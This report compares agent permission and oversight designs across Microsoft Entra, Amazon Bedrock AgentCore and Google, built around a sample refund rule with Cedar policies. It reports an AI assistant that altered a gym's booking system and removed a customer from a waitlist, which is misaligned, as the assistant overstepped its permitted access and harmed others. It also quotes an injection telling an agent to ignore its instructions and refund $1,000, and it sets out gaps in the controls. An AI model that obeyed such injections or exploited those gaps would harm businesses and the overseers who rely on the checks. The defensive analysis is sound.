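# Do AI agent platforms converge on the same permission and oversight designs?

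## What controls an AI agent has, and what convergence would mean

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions that change other systems. Software that reads a complaint, looks up the order and refunds the customer is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains a shop's returns policy is not. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses a similar definition, which excludes simple chatbots because their model does not control the steps of the work. An agent's model acts through tools, which are functions or outside services it can call. A tool call is a short structured message that names the tool and supplies values for it, such as an order number and a refund amount.

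A platform vendor sells the environment in which its customers build, run or manage agents. General-purpose platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore from Amazon's cloud business AWS, support agents of any kind. Vertical platforms serve a single industry or business function. Salesforce's Agentforce can serve as an example for customer service, since its agents work inside the sales and service software that Salesforce already sells. The distinction is not sharp, because Salesforce also offers Agentforce for other office work.

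Every vendor has to decide what an agent may do, who must approve it, what the system records and how someone can stop it. Convergence would mean that vendors are coming to the same decisions. They could easily agree on some of these and differ on others, which is hard to see when controls are described in general words like "guardrails", so it helps to compare how each platform handles the same specific rule.

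### The refund rule

A customer-service agent may issue refunds of up to $200 on its own. It needs a supervisor's approval for larger refunds and may never refund more than $1,000. It may read only the record of the customer whose case it is handling.

The refund rule is an invented example, but it is close to what people are building. In a forum for developers on Shopify, the online-shop company, the post *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200* describes a planned support agent with a hard cap of about $200 per refund, an automatic pause after a run of errors, and a receipt for every action. As worded, the example rule covers a refund of exactly $200 twice. The sensible reading leaves that refund to the agent, but someone has to choose a reading before software can apply the rule.

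### One refund, six controls

Suppose a customer writes that a $340 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent finds the order and produces a tool call to refund $340. Six parts of the agent's controls affect what happens next: identity, permission, the enforcement point, the approval gate, the record of actions and the means of stopping the agent.

The payment system first has to establish who is calling. An agent identity is an account or credential by which systems recognise one agent, separate from its user's. A common shortcut is to let the agent log in with an employee's credentials. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), logs then cannot separate the agent's actions from the employee's. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell human activity from agent activity.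 The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that developers give each agent its own keys or certificates and that systems reject any agent missing from a trusted registry.

The next control is permission, which determines what this particular agent may do. Many systems handle it with OAuth, a standard that lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives an access token, a string that represents a specific scope and duration of access, and the owner can revoke it without cutting off every other program. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a user who lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. OAuth lets each server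 define what its scopes mean, so the refund agent's token may well cover "refunds" with no mention of $200.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of this principle in 1975, in a tutorial on protecting information stored in computers. The refund rule's clause about records applies it by allowing the agent to open only the file of the customer with the broken coffee machine.

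Least privilege is easy to apply to an agent that issues refunds, because the work is narrow and someone can list the necessary access in advance. Nobody can do this for a general office assistant. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves open how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. Permissions can also create risks in combination. An agent that may read a customer database and send email can leak the database, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out, and access control cannot distinguish the harmful use of those two permissions from the harmless one.

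Software then has to compare the $340 with the rule. The enforcement point is where software checks an agent's action and allows or refuses it, and it could be in several places. The prompt is the weakest option. An instruction to ask before refunding more than $200 makes a violation less likely, but nothing stops the refund if the model produces it anyway. A check in the agent's own code is firmer. *Five Primitives* describes this as the most common approach in practice but rates it the weakest in structure, because the check can fail together with the agent and the same team edits both under the same deadlines.

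A gateway, a separate program through which the agent's calls must pass, avoids that problem. *Five Primitives* also objects to gateways, because they can allow or block the route to the payments service without judging which payments go through. That objection applies to gateways that check only the destination. The gateway described in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* evaluates the values inside each tool call, outside the agent's code, so it could distinguish a $340 refund from a $140 one.

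It matters when a system checks an agent's permissions, as well as where. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for a rule check on every credential request and every action. In one scenario from the joint guidance, a support-ticket agent relies on stored authorisation decisions instead of fresh ones, and an attacker who has compromised a scheduling component then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

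The position of the check matters because outsiders can influence the model. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. OpenAI's guide gives an example of malicious input in which a message tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers may never eliminate the problem, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

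The result is a version of an older fault, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a trusted program into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write statistics into a system directory. A user named the billing file in that directory as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file, although the permission was never meant for the user's output.

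David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends putting effort into fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do. Under the refund rule, a check that reads the amount would send the planted $1,000 request to a supervisor and refuse one for $1,001. A planted request for $150 would go straight through, because the check caps the loss from each refund but does not detect the attack.

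The honest $340 request now reaches the approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person to agree. The joint guidance insists that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends showing the supervisor the proposed action, the reasoning, the data sources and the likely consequences, and in most cases blocking the action if nobody answers in time. It also warns that sending every action to a person leads people to approve requests without properly reviewing them. The design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the tool and its exact arguments and gives it an expiry time, so nobody can reuse the approval of a $340 refund for one of $940. Under a looser design, the supervisor might be approving refunds to this customer in general.

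Vendors give different advice on when an agent's actions need approval. OpenAI lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows, which suggests that an agent can issue small refunds on its own. AWS's baseline lists financial transactions, with no mention of size, among the operations that need stricter approval. Read literally, this would require a supervisor to approve even a $20 refund.

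The system should keep a record of the payment once the supervisor has approved it and the money has moved. *AGL-1* (2026) lists as minimum evidence the agent's identity, the steps of its plan, the tool calls with their inputs and outputs, the state of any approval, the result, how the system handled exceptions, and any rollback or repair. For the coffee machine, the record would include the agent's name, the order, $340, the supervisor's decision and the payment system's reply. AWS would add the reviewer's identity and the times of the request and the answer. *Five Primitives* objects to conventional logging because one party writes, stores and displays the evidence of its own behaviour. The joint guidance advises running agents where they have no write access to logs. It also warns that when several agents share a task, fragmented logs make it hard to assign responsibility for a wrong payment.

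The last control is a way to stop the agent, which can range from a kill switch to the withdrawal of a single token. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also describes a circuit breaker, which halts the agent and hands the case to a person after repeated failures or repeated refusals by the policy check. Advice that the Australian Signals Directorate published in July 2026 also includes mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent during a task. However, stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. In August 2026 the Directorate discussed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Similarly, if an agent is stopped only after the $340 has left the account, the shop has to ask a customer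 to send the money back.

### Four levels of agreement

Some writers already see convergence. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, looked at five platforms, including Agentforce, and found them moving toward standard agent loops, registries and auditable controls. The evidence is mostly product briefs, technical blogs and documentation from the vendors, which can show that two vendors both offer an approval step but not that the same refund would wait for approval on both. Catalogues such as the AI Agent Index, which compile what developers disclose about their agents, mostly have the same limit.

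A scale with four levels separates these claims. It is this reference's own device; no vendor or standards body uses it.

1. Same control function. Both vendors let a customer require approval for refunds above $200. One may run the check in the agent's own code and the other at a gateway, so a manipulated agent might get past the first and not the second.
2. Same enforcement point. Both check the refund at a gateway outside the agent. They may still use incompatible credentials and message formats, in which case a refund agent from one vendor cannot present its authority to the other's gateway.
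3. Same protocol. Both accept OAuth tokens and reach the refund tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to tools and data. The messages now match, but one vendor may apply the $200 limit to each refund and the other to the day's total.
4. Same meaning of a rule. Given the same request and the same history, both platforms pay, wait or refuse alike.

The levels are not strictly ordered. Two vendors could give the refund rule the same meaning but enforce it in different places, which would be good enough for many customers if both places are hard to bypass.

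Agreement on meaning is the hardest to reach, and it can fail inside a single vendor's documentation. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which explains the language AgentCore uses for rules, describes a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less", but the code beneath it permits only amounts below 500. The software therefore refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the English description allows. Elsewhere AWS words a very similar rule as "less than $500", which matches the code. This is a slip in a teaching example and affects one amount, but the refund rule has the same kind of gap at $200.

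Whether larger payouts reach a supervisor depends on what the platform counts. Suppose a customer with three broken items requests three refunds of $150. A limit on each refund lets the agent pay out $450 without involving a supervisor, while a limit on the case total holds the second request, which brings the sum to $300. AWS's tools support both, since a rule can check the current request alone or keep a running total. That total covers only one session, so it restarts at zero if the customer returns the next day in a new conversation. Another vendor could describe its feature in the same words but keep the total by customer or by calendar month, and its agents could then pay out quite different amounts.

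### Why the level matters

A retailer might run its refund agent on Salesforce's platform and a separate agent for delivery complaints on Amazon's. If the two vendors agree only on functions, the retailer has to write and test the refund rule twice, and combine two sets of logs when something goes wrong. It may also miss that a customer can get $150 from each agent, $300 in total, without a supervisor's approval, because neither payment exceeds that agent's limit. A shared protocol would make the systems easier to connect but wouldn't solve this problem. The retailer needs a rule that means the same on both platforms and a total that both can read.

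It is hard for a regulator to word one requirement for every platform. Singapore's guidance covers all organisations that deploy agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Singapore asks them to define checkpoints that need human approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' summary, *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. A shop with an approval gate at $200 could claim to comply, and so could one with a gate at $1,000 or one that merely instructs the model to ask first. If platforms shared an enforcement point, a regulator could require a check there and an auditor could verify it. If they share only the function, a requirement precise enough to test will fit only some platforms, and one loose enough to fit them all will not determine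 whether the $340 refund has to wait for a supervisor.

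## Microsoft: agents managed as identities in a company directory

Microsoft builds its controls around identity. Its directory, Microsoft Entra ID, holds the accounts of a company's staff and software and determines which systems each may sign in to. Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft lists as generally available, adds AI agents to the directory as a separate kind of account. A company can then manage an agent somewhat like an employee, by opening an account for it, naming someone responsible, limiting what the account can reach and closing it when the work ends. This works well for deciding which systems an agent may use, but much less well for judging a single $340 refund, because the directory doesn't receive the amount.

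### Blueprints, identities and sponsors

Suppose a retailer wants one refund agent for North America and another for Europe. It starts with an agent identity blueprint, which is a template for agents of one kind. The blueprint records who published the agent and what roles it offers, and it holds the credentials, such as a certificate or a secret key. Within the directory, Microsoft allows a blueprint only to create and remove agent identities. The retailer's software uses the blueprint to create an identity for each region.

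Each agent identity has its own ID number and display name but no password, key or certificate. When the European agent needs access to something, the blueprint uses its credentials to get the agent a token. The retailer therefore has fewer secrets to protect, but anyone who stole the blueprint's credentials could request tokens for both agents.

Permissions can pass down from the blueprint too. The blueprint lists the permissions its agents need, and an administrator sees this list when deciding whether to approve them. Listing a permission does not grant it. If the administrator consents to an inheritable permission on the blueprint, every agent identity the company has made from it receives that permission automatically. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, some high-privilege permissions cannot be inherited. Administrators can also grant a permission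 to a single identity, which is the better choice if only the European agent needs an extra system. Granting it on the blueprint would be quicker but would give the North American agent access it doesn't need.

The retailer can also shut down both refund agents with one action by disabling the blueprint, which prevents all its agent identities from authenticating.

An agent's owners administer it, and its sponsor is the person or group accountable for it, whom the security team would contact after an incident. Sponsors can disable an agent but cannot switch it back on, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. A customer-service manager who sponsors a refund agent could therefore halt it if it misbehaved, but an owner or administrator would have to restart it. If the manager leaves the company, the directory can transfer the sponsorship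 automatically, a feature that Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) lists as generally available. Another policy, still in preview, notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455.

Microsoft says in its 2026 Digital Defense Report, as quoted in Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, that no environment should have an agent "without a human to answer for it". Its product is not quite that strict. Microsoft writes that agent identities "can have" a sponsor, and the policies that let a company set a minimum number of sponsors are in preview.

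### What happens at the token request

An agent's access depends on tokens, as in the OAuth standard. Microsoft describes a sequence that would run as follows for the refund agent:

1. The agent asks Entra for an access token for the refund service. Each token has one subject, the identity that receives it, and one audience, the system that will accept it. The agent typically needs another token for the customer database.
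2. Entra checks the request against the company's Conditional Access policies. These are if-then rules, such as "if this agent is at high risk of compromise, block it".
3. Entra issues the token if the request satisfies the policies, and otherwise refuses.
4. The agent presents the token to the refund service, which verifies it and uses the details inside to decide what the agent may do.

Entra makes its decision in the third step, and the refund service makes the final one in the fourth. Entra repeats its check only when it issues or refreshes a token. Some systems support Continuous Access Evaluation, which can enforce a change almost immediately after certain events. On other systems, an agent that comes under suspicion a minute after receiving its token could keep using that token until it expires.

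The check also works only if the refund service uses Entra. If the service accepts an API key, a fixed secret string that identifies the caller, the agent never requests a token, so Conditional Access does not apply.

The policies that apply depend on whose authority the agent is using. In the most common arrangement, an employee signs in and the agent acts on the employee's behalf. The agent exchanges the employee's token for one that works only at the refund service. The new token names the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor. Policies for employees apply, so the retailer could require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint) before an employee authorises the agent.

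An agent that processes refunds overnight, with nobody signed in, acts under its own identity, so policies aimed at agents apply to it. They do not apply when the same agent works on behalf of a signed-in employee. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records that Microsoft has clarified this point in its documentation more than once. A retailer that blocks its refund agent through an agent policy may therefore find it still issuing refunds for daytime staff. Disabling the agent's blueprint is a surer way to stop it.

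Some agents also have their own user account, with a mailbox and access to chat, so that they can work as members of a team. Entra treats this account separately from the agent identity behind it. Microsoft's *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents* warns that a policy for one does not protect the other, so administrators have to write a policy for each. A policy for "all users" doesn't cover these accounts either.

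### What Conditional Access can require of an agent

Conditional Access can attach many requirements to a human user's sign-in, but almost none of them applied to agents at the start of 2026. Farooque (2026), in *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra*, reported that the only grant control for agents was "block", so a policy could do nothing with a matching request except block it. Multi-factor authentication and rules about devices, locations and session length did not apply. Farooque, who works at Microsoft, explained that these controls assume a person at a device who can respond to a prompt.

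Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* still lists "block" as the only control for an agent identity. For an agent's user account, however, an administrator can now require a device that meets the company's security rules, or limit the networks from which the agent connects. Both options work only for agents that run on a managed machine, such as a cloud PC. An agent that runs directly in a vendor's cloud has no device to check, so a device requirement would lock it out. Multi-factor authentication remains a control for the people agents serve.

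Administrators can block agents selectively. They can label agents with custom attributes, such as "approved for payments", and block every agent without the label. They can also block only agents that Entra rates as likely to be compromised. A report-only mode shows them which agents a policy would block before they turn it on.

In October 2026 Microsoft announced controls that do more than block agents. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes two of them. Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the authority an approved task needs, only while the task lasts, and never more than its user has. Dynamic Conditional Access tightens restrictions as an agent's risk rises. It can limit the agent to read-only access, reduce the data it can access, require verified approval from a person, or stop the agent.

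In one example from the announcement, similar to the refund rule, an agent that processes expenses encounters suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its job. The system removes its permission to approve expenses but still lets it review them. This would limit the damage from a prompt injection without stopping the agent's harmless work, if the system detects the change in behaviour. An injected request for an ordinary $150 refund would be harder to detect in an agent whose job is to issue such refunds.

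Microsoft puts these controls outside the model for much the same reason that the UK National Cyber Security Centre argues for fixed limits. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes Nadim Abdo, Microsoft's vice president for identity and network access, as saying, "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority."

### Agent 365 and its registry

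Agent 365 is Microsoft's control plane, the software a company uses to register, monitor and set rules for its agents. It went on general sale in May 2026 at $15 per user per month, or as part of a larger Microsoft 365 package. According to an August change in *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026), Conditional Access for agents now also requires an Agent 365 licence, although Microsoft's overview of the feature describes enforcement as still to come.

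The core of Agent 365 is a registry that lists a company's agents, their owners and the tools they use. Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents by 17 November. This figure counts registry entries, some of which the software can add by itself, so it is a poor measure of how many agents need anyone's approval for anything.

The registry also covers agents from Microsoft's competitors. At the May launch, Microsoft connected it to Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud to find and list agents there, and promised that administrators would soon be able to start, stop and delete them. In November, Microsoft began automatically giving connected agents an Entra Agent ID. These include agents from Amazon's AgentCore, Google, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft expects to complete the rollout in December.

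The retailer from the previous section, with one agent on Salesforce and another on Amazon, could therefore see both in one place and apply some of the same access policies to them. It would still lack a shared refund limit. An Entra identity affects access only where a system checks access with Entra, and an Amazon agent that reaches the refund service with Amazon credentials would not trigger that check. The registry is also Microsoft's own product, not a common standard. Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reports that the company pursues open standards separately, through an AI Transparency Initiative with the US standards institute NIST and 40 organisations.

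Other controls cover agents on employees' computers, such as the assistant OpenClaw or Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which staff may install without telling anyone. Intune, Microsoft's device management software, can block the common ways of running OpenClaw. Defender, its security software, is meant to interrupt a coding agent while it is running if it appears to be doing something malicious, such as copying out sensitive data. This moves enforcement from the directory to the machine, where software can monitor what the agent does. However, Defender checks for signs of an attack, so it is unlikely to flag a well-formed refund of $1,500.

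Many of these features are not finished products. The table gives the most recent status that Microsoft has announced or documented for each.

| Feature | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Entra Agent ID: blueprints and agent identities | Generally available |
| Blocking agent identities through Conditional Access | Available, though the policy menu still labels agents "preview" |
| Agent risk as a condition in a policy | Preview |
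| Device and network rules for agents' user accounts | Preview |
| Agent 365 for agents that act for a user or under their own identity | Generally available, May 2026 |
| Agent 365 for agents that take part in team workflows | Preview, May 2026 |
| Registry links to Amazon and Google | Preview, May 2026 |
| Entra identities for agents on other vendors' platforms | Preview, rollout due to finish in December 2026 |
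| Runtime blocking through Defender, and Intune rules for local agents | Preview scheduled for June 2026 |
| Dynamic agent risk, a continuously updated risk rating | Preview, November 2026 |
| Dynamic Permissions and Dynamic Conditional Access | Announced October 2026 |

### Where the refund rule would go

Conditional Access checks who is requesting access and to which system. In the broken coffee machine example, the refund agent requests a token for the refund service. The $340 amount appears only later, in the call the agent makes with that token. If the agent uses the same token for three $150 refunds, the directory makes only one decision and has no information about the $450 total.

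The retailer therefore has to enforce the dollar limits in the refund service, or in another program that reads each call. Microsoft's tools let that program reliably identify the caller. The retailer can register the refund service in Entra as a protected application and define permissions for it, perhaps one for small refunds and one for large. When a call arrives, the service verifies the token and checks the amount against the caller's permissions. It pays refunds of $200 or less if the caller has the small-refund permission, requires the large-refund permission for refunds above $200 and up to $1,000, and refuses anything larger. This check is a few lines of the retailer's own code, and nothing in the directory would reveal a mistake in it.

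Supervisor approval is harder to build. One design would give the large-refund permission only to supervisors. To issue the $340 refund, a supervisor would sign in with multi-factor authentication, and the agent would act on the supervisor's behalf. The token would be good evidence of who authorised the agent but not of what they agreed to, so the service would also need something like the fingerprinted approvals in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*.

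Temporary access has the same weakness. In November, Microsoft extended Privileged Identity Management to AI agents in preview (Microsoft, 2026). The service grants powerful roles only when they are needed. The retailer could use it to let the agent issue large refunds for a short time, which shortens the period of risk but does not cap or check any single payment.

Dynamic Permissions may eventually provide the approval step, because it can require verified human approval for higher-impact actions. The announcement describes the feature's limits in terms of tasks, impact and risk, and does not mention dollar amounts. If a customer can define "higher impact" as a refund above $200, Microsoft's platform could hold the $340 payment for a supervisor without special code in the refund service. If not, the retailer will still have to write that code.

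The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance says the agent should never decide when to ask for human review. According to Mondaq, the Digital Defense Report calls over-reliance on human review "a systemic risk" because the system that decides whether to involve a person is often the same one an attacker is trying to manipulate.

The application must also enforce the last clause of the rule, which limits the agent to one customer's record. A token lets the agent into the customer database, which must then determine which record belongs to the case. When the agent acts for a signed-in employee, it can access only what that employee may see, but a customer-service employee can usually open any customer's file.

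### Gaps in the logs

Entra Agent ID exists largely to let companies tell agents from people and other software, but the directory's audit logs don't separate them by default. The logs list an agent identity's operations under "service principal", the general type for software accounts, and those of an agent's user account under "user", as they would an employee's. The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach a company's Microsoft data, have the same problem.

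Microsoft suggests a workaround in its FAQ. An investigator can look up the ID from a log entry in the directory to see what kind of account it belongs to, or match the entry with the sign-in logs, which identify the account. A company could automate the lookup. But someone has to know that this step is necessary, and a person reading the raw log after a mistaken refund might well conclude that an employee had issued it.

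On the platforms that support it, Agent 365's registry offers a more direct view, showing what someone asked an agent to do, what the agent did, which tools it called and whether it succeeded. That should be enough to find the call to the refund service. The supervisor's approval would be on record only if the retailer's own system had stored it.

Two other documented faults affect how companies give agents access. The Entra workflow through which users ask an administrator to approve a program's permissions does not work correctly for requests from agent identities, so Microsoft advises contacting the administrator directly. Agent identities also cannot use single sign-on, in which one login opens many web applications, so they have to connect through programming interfaces. If an older refund system has only a web login page, its owner may be tempted to go back to lending the agent an employee's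 login.

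## Amazon and Google: rules checked between the agent and its tools

Microsoft's directory issues a token before it has any information about the payment. Amazon and Google check later, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, after the agent has produced a call to refund $340 for the coffee machine. Amazon's rules can use the refund amount, but Google's ordinary access rules cannot. Google's gateway can also send the proposed call to a language model, which compares it with a rule written in plain English.

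Amazon's product is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which governs agents that AWS's customers build. AWS announced the preview in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) and the general release, in thirteen regions, in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026). The product is separate from Amazon's policy towards other companies' shopping agents on its retail site.

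### From tool call to verdict

A retailer connects its refund tool and customer database to the gateway, then attaches a policy engine that holds its rules. When the agent calls the refund tool, four things happen:

1. The gateway verifies the caller's credentials.
2. It describes the call in four parts. The principal is the caller, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway itself, and the context contains the values in the call, such as the order number and the amount.
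3. The policy engine compares this request with the retailer's policies. They are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules.
4. The gateway passes the call to the tool or refuses it.

The principal is whoever the credentials identify, which may not be the agent. AWS's *Schema constraints* allows two kinds of principal, a user identified by an OAuth token or an identity from AWS's own access system. An agent that presents an employee's token therefore counts as that employee. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Amazon announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity.

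Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. The engine refuses any call that no policy permits, and one matching forbid policy overrides every permit, regardless of order. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends forbid policies for limits that nobody should loosen by accident, because a broad permit added later cannot override them. Forbid policies can also serve as a kill switch. AWS gives one with no conditions that stops every tool call through the gateway, and another that turns off only a refund tool.

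The gateway also applies the policies when an agent requests the list of available tools. It leaves out any tool that the policies would refuse in every case, according to AWS's May 2026 post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. If no policy permits a tool that deletes customer accounts, the agent's model never receives its name. The refund tool stays on the list because the policies permit some refunds.

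### Three refunds under Cedar

Two policies cover the dollar limits in the refund rule, apart from the supervisor's approval:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway address>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
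};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway address>"
)
when { context.input.amount > 1000 };
```

- **$150:** The permit policy matches and the forbid policy does not, so the gateway passes the call to the refund tool.
- **$600:** Neither policy matches. The gateway refuses the call by default.
- **$1,500:** The forbid policy matches, and the gateway refuses the call.

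The agent is refused both a $600 refund and a $1,500 refund, although the refund rule treats the two amounts differently. The forbid policy doesn't change any outcome when these are the only two policies, but it becomes important once the retailer adds a way to approve larger refunds.

The code assumes the refund tool declares its amount as a whole number. If the tool accepts dollars and cents as a decimal, AgentCore assigns the amount a different type and `<= 200` no longer works. The developer blog chaosreload shows the longer form for a decimal limit, `lessThan(decimal("1000.0"))`. Counting in cents, with a limit of 20000, would avoid the problem.

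The clause about customer records needs a trustworthy source for the customer's identity. If the token names the customer, Cedar can compare that name with the one in the call. AWS points out that the model cannot alter the token, but the model does supply the values in the call. Its control over the amount hardly matters, because the tool pays the same figure that the gateway checked. Its control over other fields, such as the order date, matters more. One of AWS's example rules refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order but takes the order date from the call, so a model could get a refund on an older order by supplying a false date.

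A retailer can fix this by writing an interceptor, a small program that the gateway runs before Cedar. In the insurance example in AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an interceptor adds the user's region to the call, and a Cedar policy then stops users in the EU from opening individual claims. The retailer's interceptor could similarly look up the real order date or the customer on the case, which Cedar cannot do because it has no access to outside data.

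### Amazon's reasons for Cedar, and the risk in translation

The May post says developers should treat the model as an untrusted actor. It rejects fixed workflows because they remove the flexibility that makes an agent useful, and it rejects human approval as the main control because reviewers tire of it. It also says checks inside the tools are hard to audit when they are scattered across many tools.

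AWS says it chose Cedar because plain English is too ambiguous for security rules and a general language such as Python is too hard to analyse. Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier calls, so evaluation always finishes, typically in under a millisecond. These restrictions also let software translate policies into mathematical formulas and prove things about them. For example, the software can detect that a policy requiring a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" will never permit anything.

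It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, an administrator adds a condition to an exception for limited-edition products. The comparison labels the new version "more permissive", although the change looks stricter. The new version permits a discount on an order of 73 items that the old version refused.

Mistakes in AWS's own documentation cast doubt on its argument that auditors without a technical background can also read Cedar. Besides the slip over a refund of exactly $500, the interceptor post includes a policy that stops policyholders from opening a summary of claims, but later describes the code as letting only policyholders open it.

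Customers do not have to write Cedar themselves, because a language model can draft the policy from an English description. The software then checks that the policy refers to real tools and fields and looks for logical errors. If it finds any, the model tries again. These checks can reject an impossible policy, but they cannot detect a valid one that differs from what the customer intended. For example, `amount < 200` and `amount <= 200` are both valid, and so is a limit of $2,000 when the customer meant $200.

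The English wording of a rule can also be ambiguous or incomplete. AWS warns against conditions such as "A or B and C", which can be read two ways, and marks "Allow processing refunds under $500" as incomplete because it doesn't say who may process them. An administrator can switch off the logical analysis, and AWS then checks only that the policy fits the tools' fields. The retailer can first test refunds of $199, $200 and $201 in a log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them.

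Amazon has continued this approach with Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's policies, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Getting a supervisor's approval

Cedar cannot return a "wait" decision, but AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes Cedar policies as approval gates. In its example, a forbid policy stops an agent from approving food benefits when a household's income has changed, and the case goes to a caseworker. Cedar only returns the refusal, so other software has to detect it, send the case to a person and act on their answer.

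Amazon offers several ways to do that. Step Functions, a workflow service that can pause until a person responds, best fits a supervisor. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop constructs for agentic workflows in healthcare and life sciences* uses it for a hospital agent that discharges patients. The agent starts a workflow that emails an outside approver, who may take hours or days to answer.

After one approval, the sample code skips the workflow for the rest of the session, and the stored approval isn't tied to a patient. If a retailer copied this pattern in a refund agent, a supervisor could approve a $340 refund and the agent could then also refund $940 without another approval.

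Another option is elicitation, an MCP feature that pauses a tool call to ask the user a question. AWS has added it to the gateway (*Extending MCP support for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, 2026). In a customer-service chat, however, the user is the customer, so customers would be approving their own refunds. The tool can instead send a link to an outside approval process, but the request still fails if the answer takes longer than the connection allows. Elicitation also works only for tools that run on an MCP server.

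Strands, AWS's framework for building agents, has a simpler option, a ready-made handler that pauses before a tool call. Classmethod's *I tried out the Human in the Loop handler for Strands Agents* demonstrates it. Like any check inside the agent's code, the handler can fail together with the agent.

None of these mechanisms makes the gateway itself require an approval. Since August 2026 the retailer has been able to add that requirement with a temporal policy, which considers earlier calls in the session as well as the current one. Temporal policies are in Dogwood, a separate open-source language that builds on Cedar and accepts every valid Cedar policy. In an example from AWS, an agent may transfer money to an account only if it has looked up that account's balance within the past hour. An approval rule could follow the same pattern:

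```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway address>"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"ApprovalTool___get_decision"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.orderId: context.input.orderId,
    output.approvedAmount: context.input.amount
  }
};
```

The approval tool in this example is invented. It would start the Step Functions workflow and return the approved amount once the supervisor agreed. The gateway would then permit a $600 refund only if the tool had returned the same order and amount within the past hour. Even if a supervisor approved $1,500 by mistake, the forbid policy would block the payment.

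This sketch still lets the agent pay the approved $600 twice within the hour, because the same approval matches both calls. The retailer would need another policy that forbids a second refund for the order, or a refund tool that rejects duplicates. InfoQ (2026) notes that agents can make several tool calls at once, so a temporal policy that works for sequential calls may fail when calls overlap. If the policy against second refunds checks for a completed refund, two simultaneous requests could both pass before either refund is complete.

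Temporal policies also lack some of what Amazon valued in Cedar. They require a stored history, they can take longer to evaluate as that history grows, and the mathematical analysis does not support them. InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language for this reason. If any policy in a set uses temporal conditions, the analysis is unavailable for the whole set, so if the retailer added the approval rule, it would also lose the formal analysis of its ordinary $200 limit.

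### A content filter inside a fixed rule

Before June 2026, AgentCore's policies used definite facts such as the caller, the tool and the amount. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that policies could also use results from Guardrails, Amazon's filters for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information. These filters can examine what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns.

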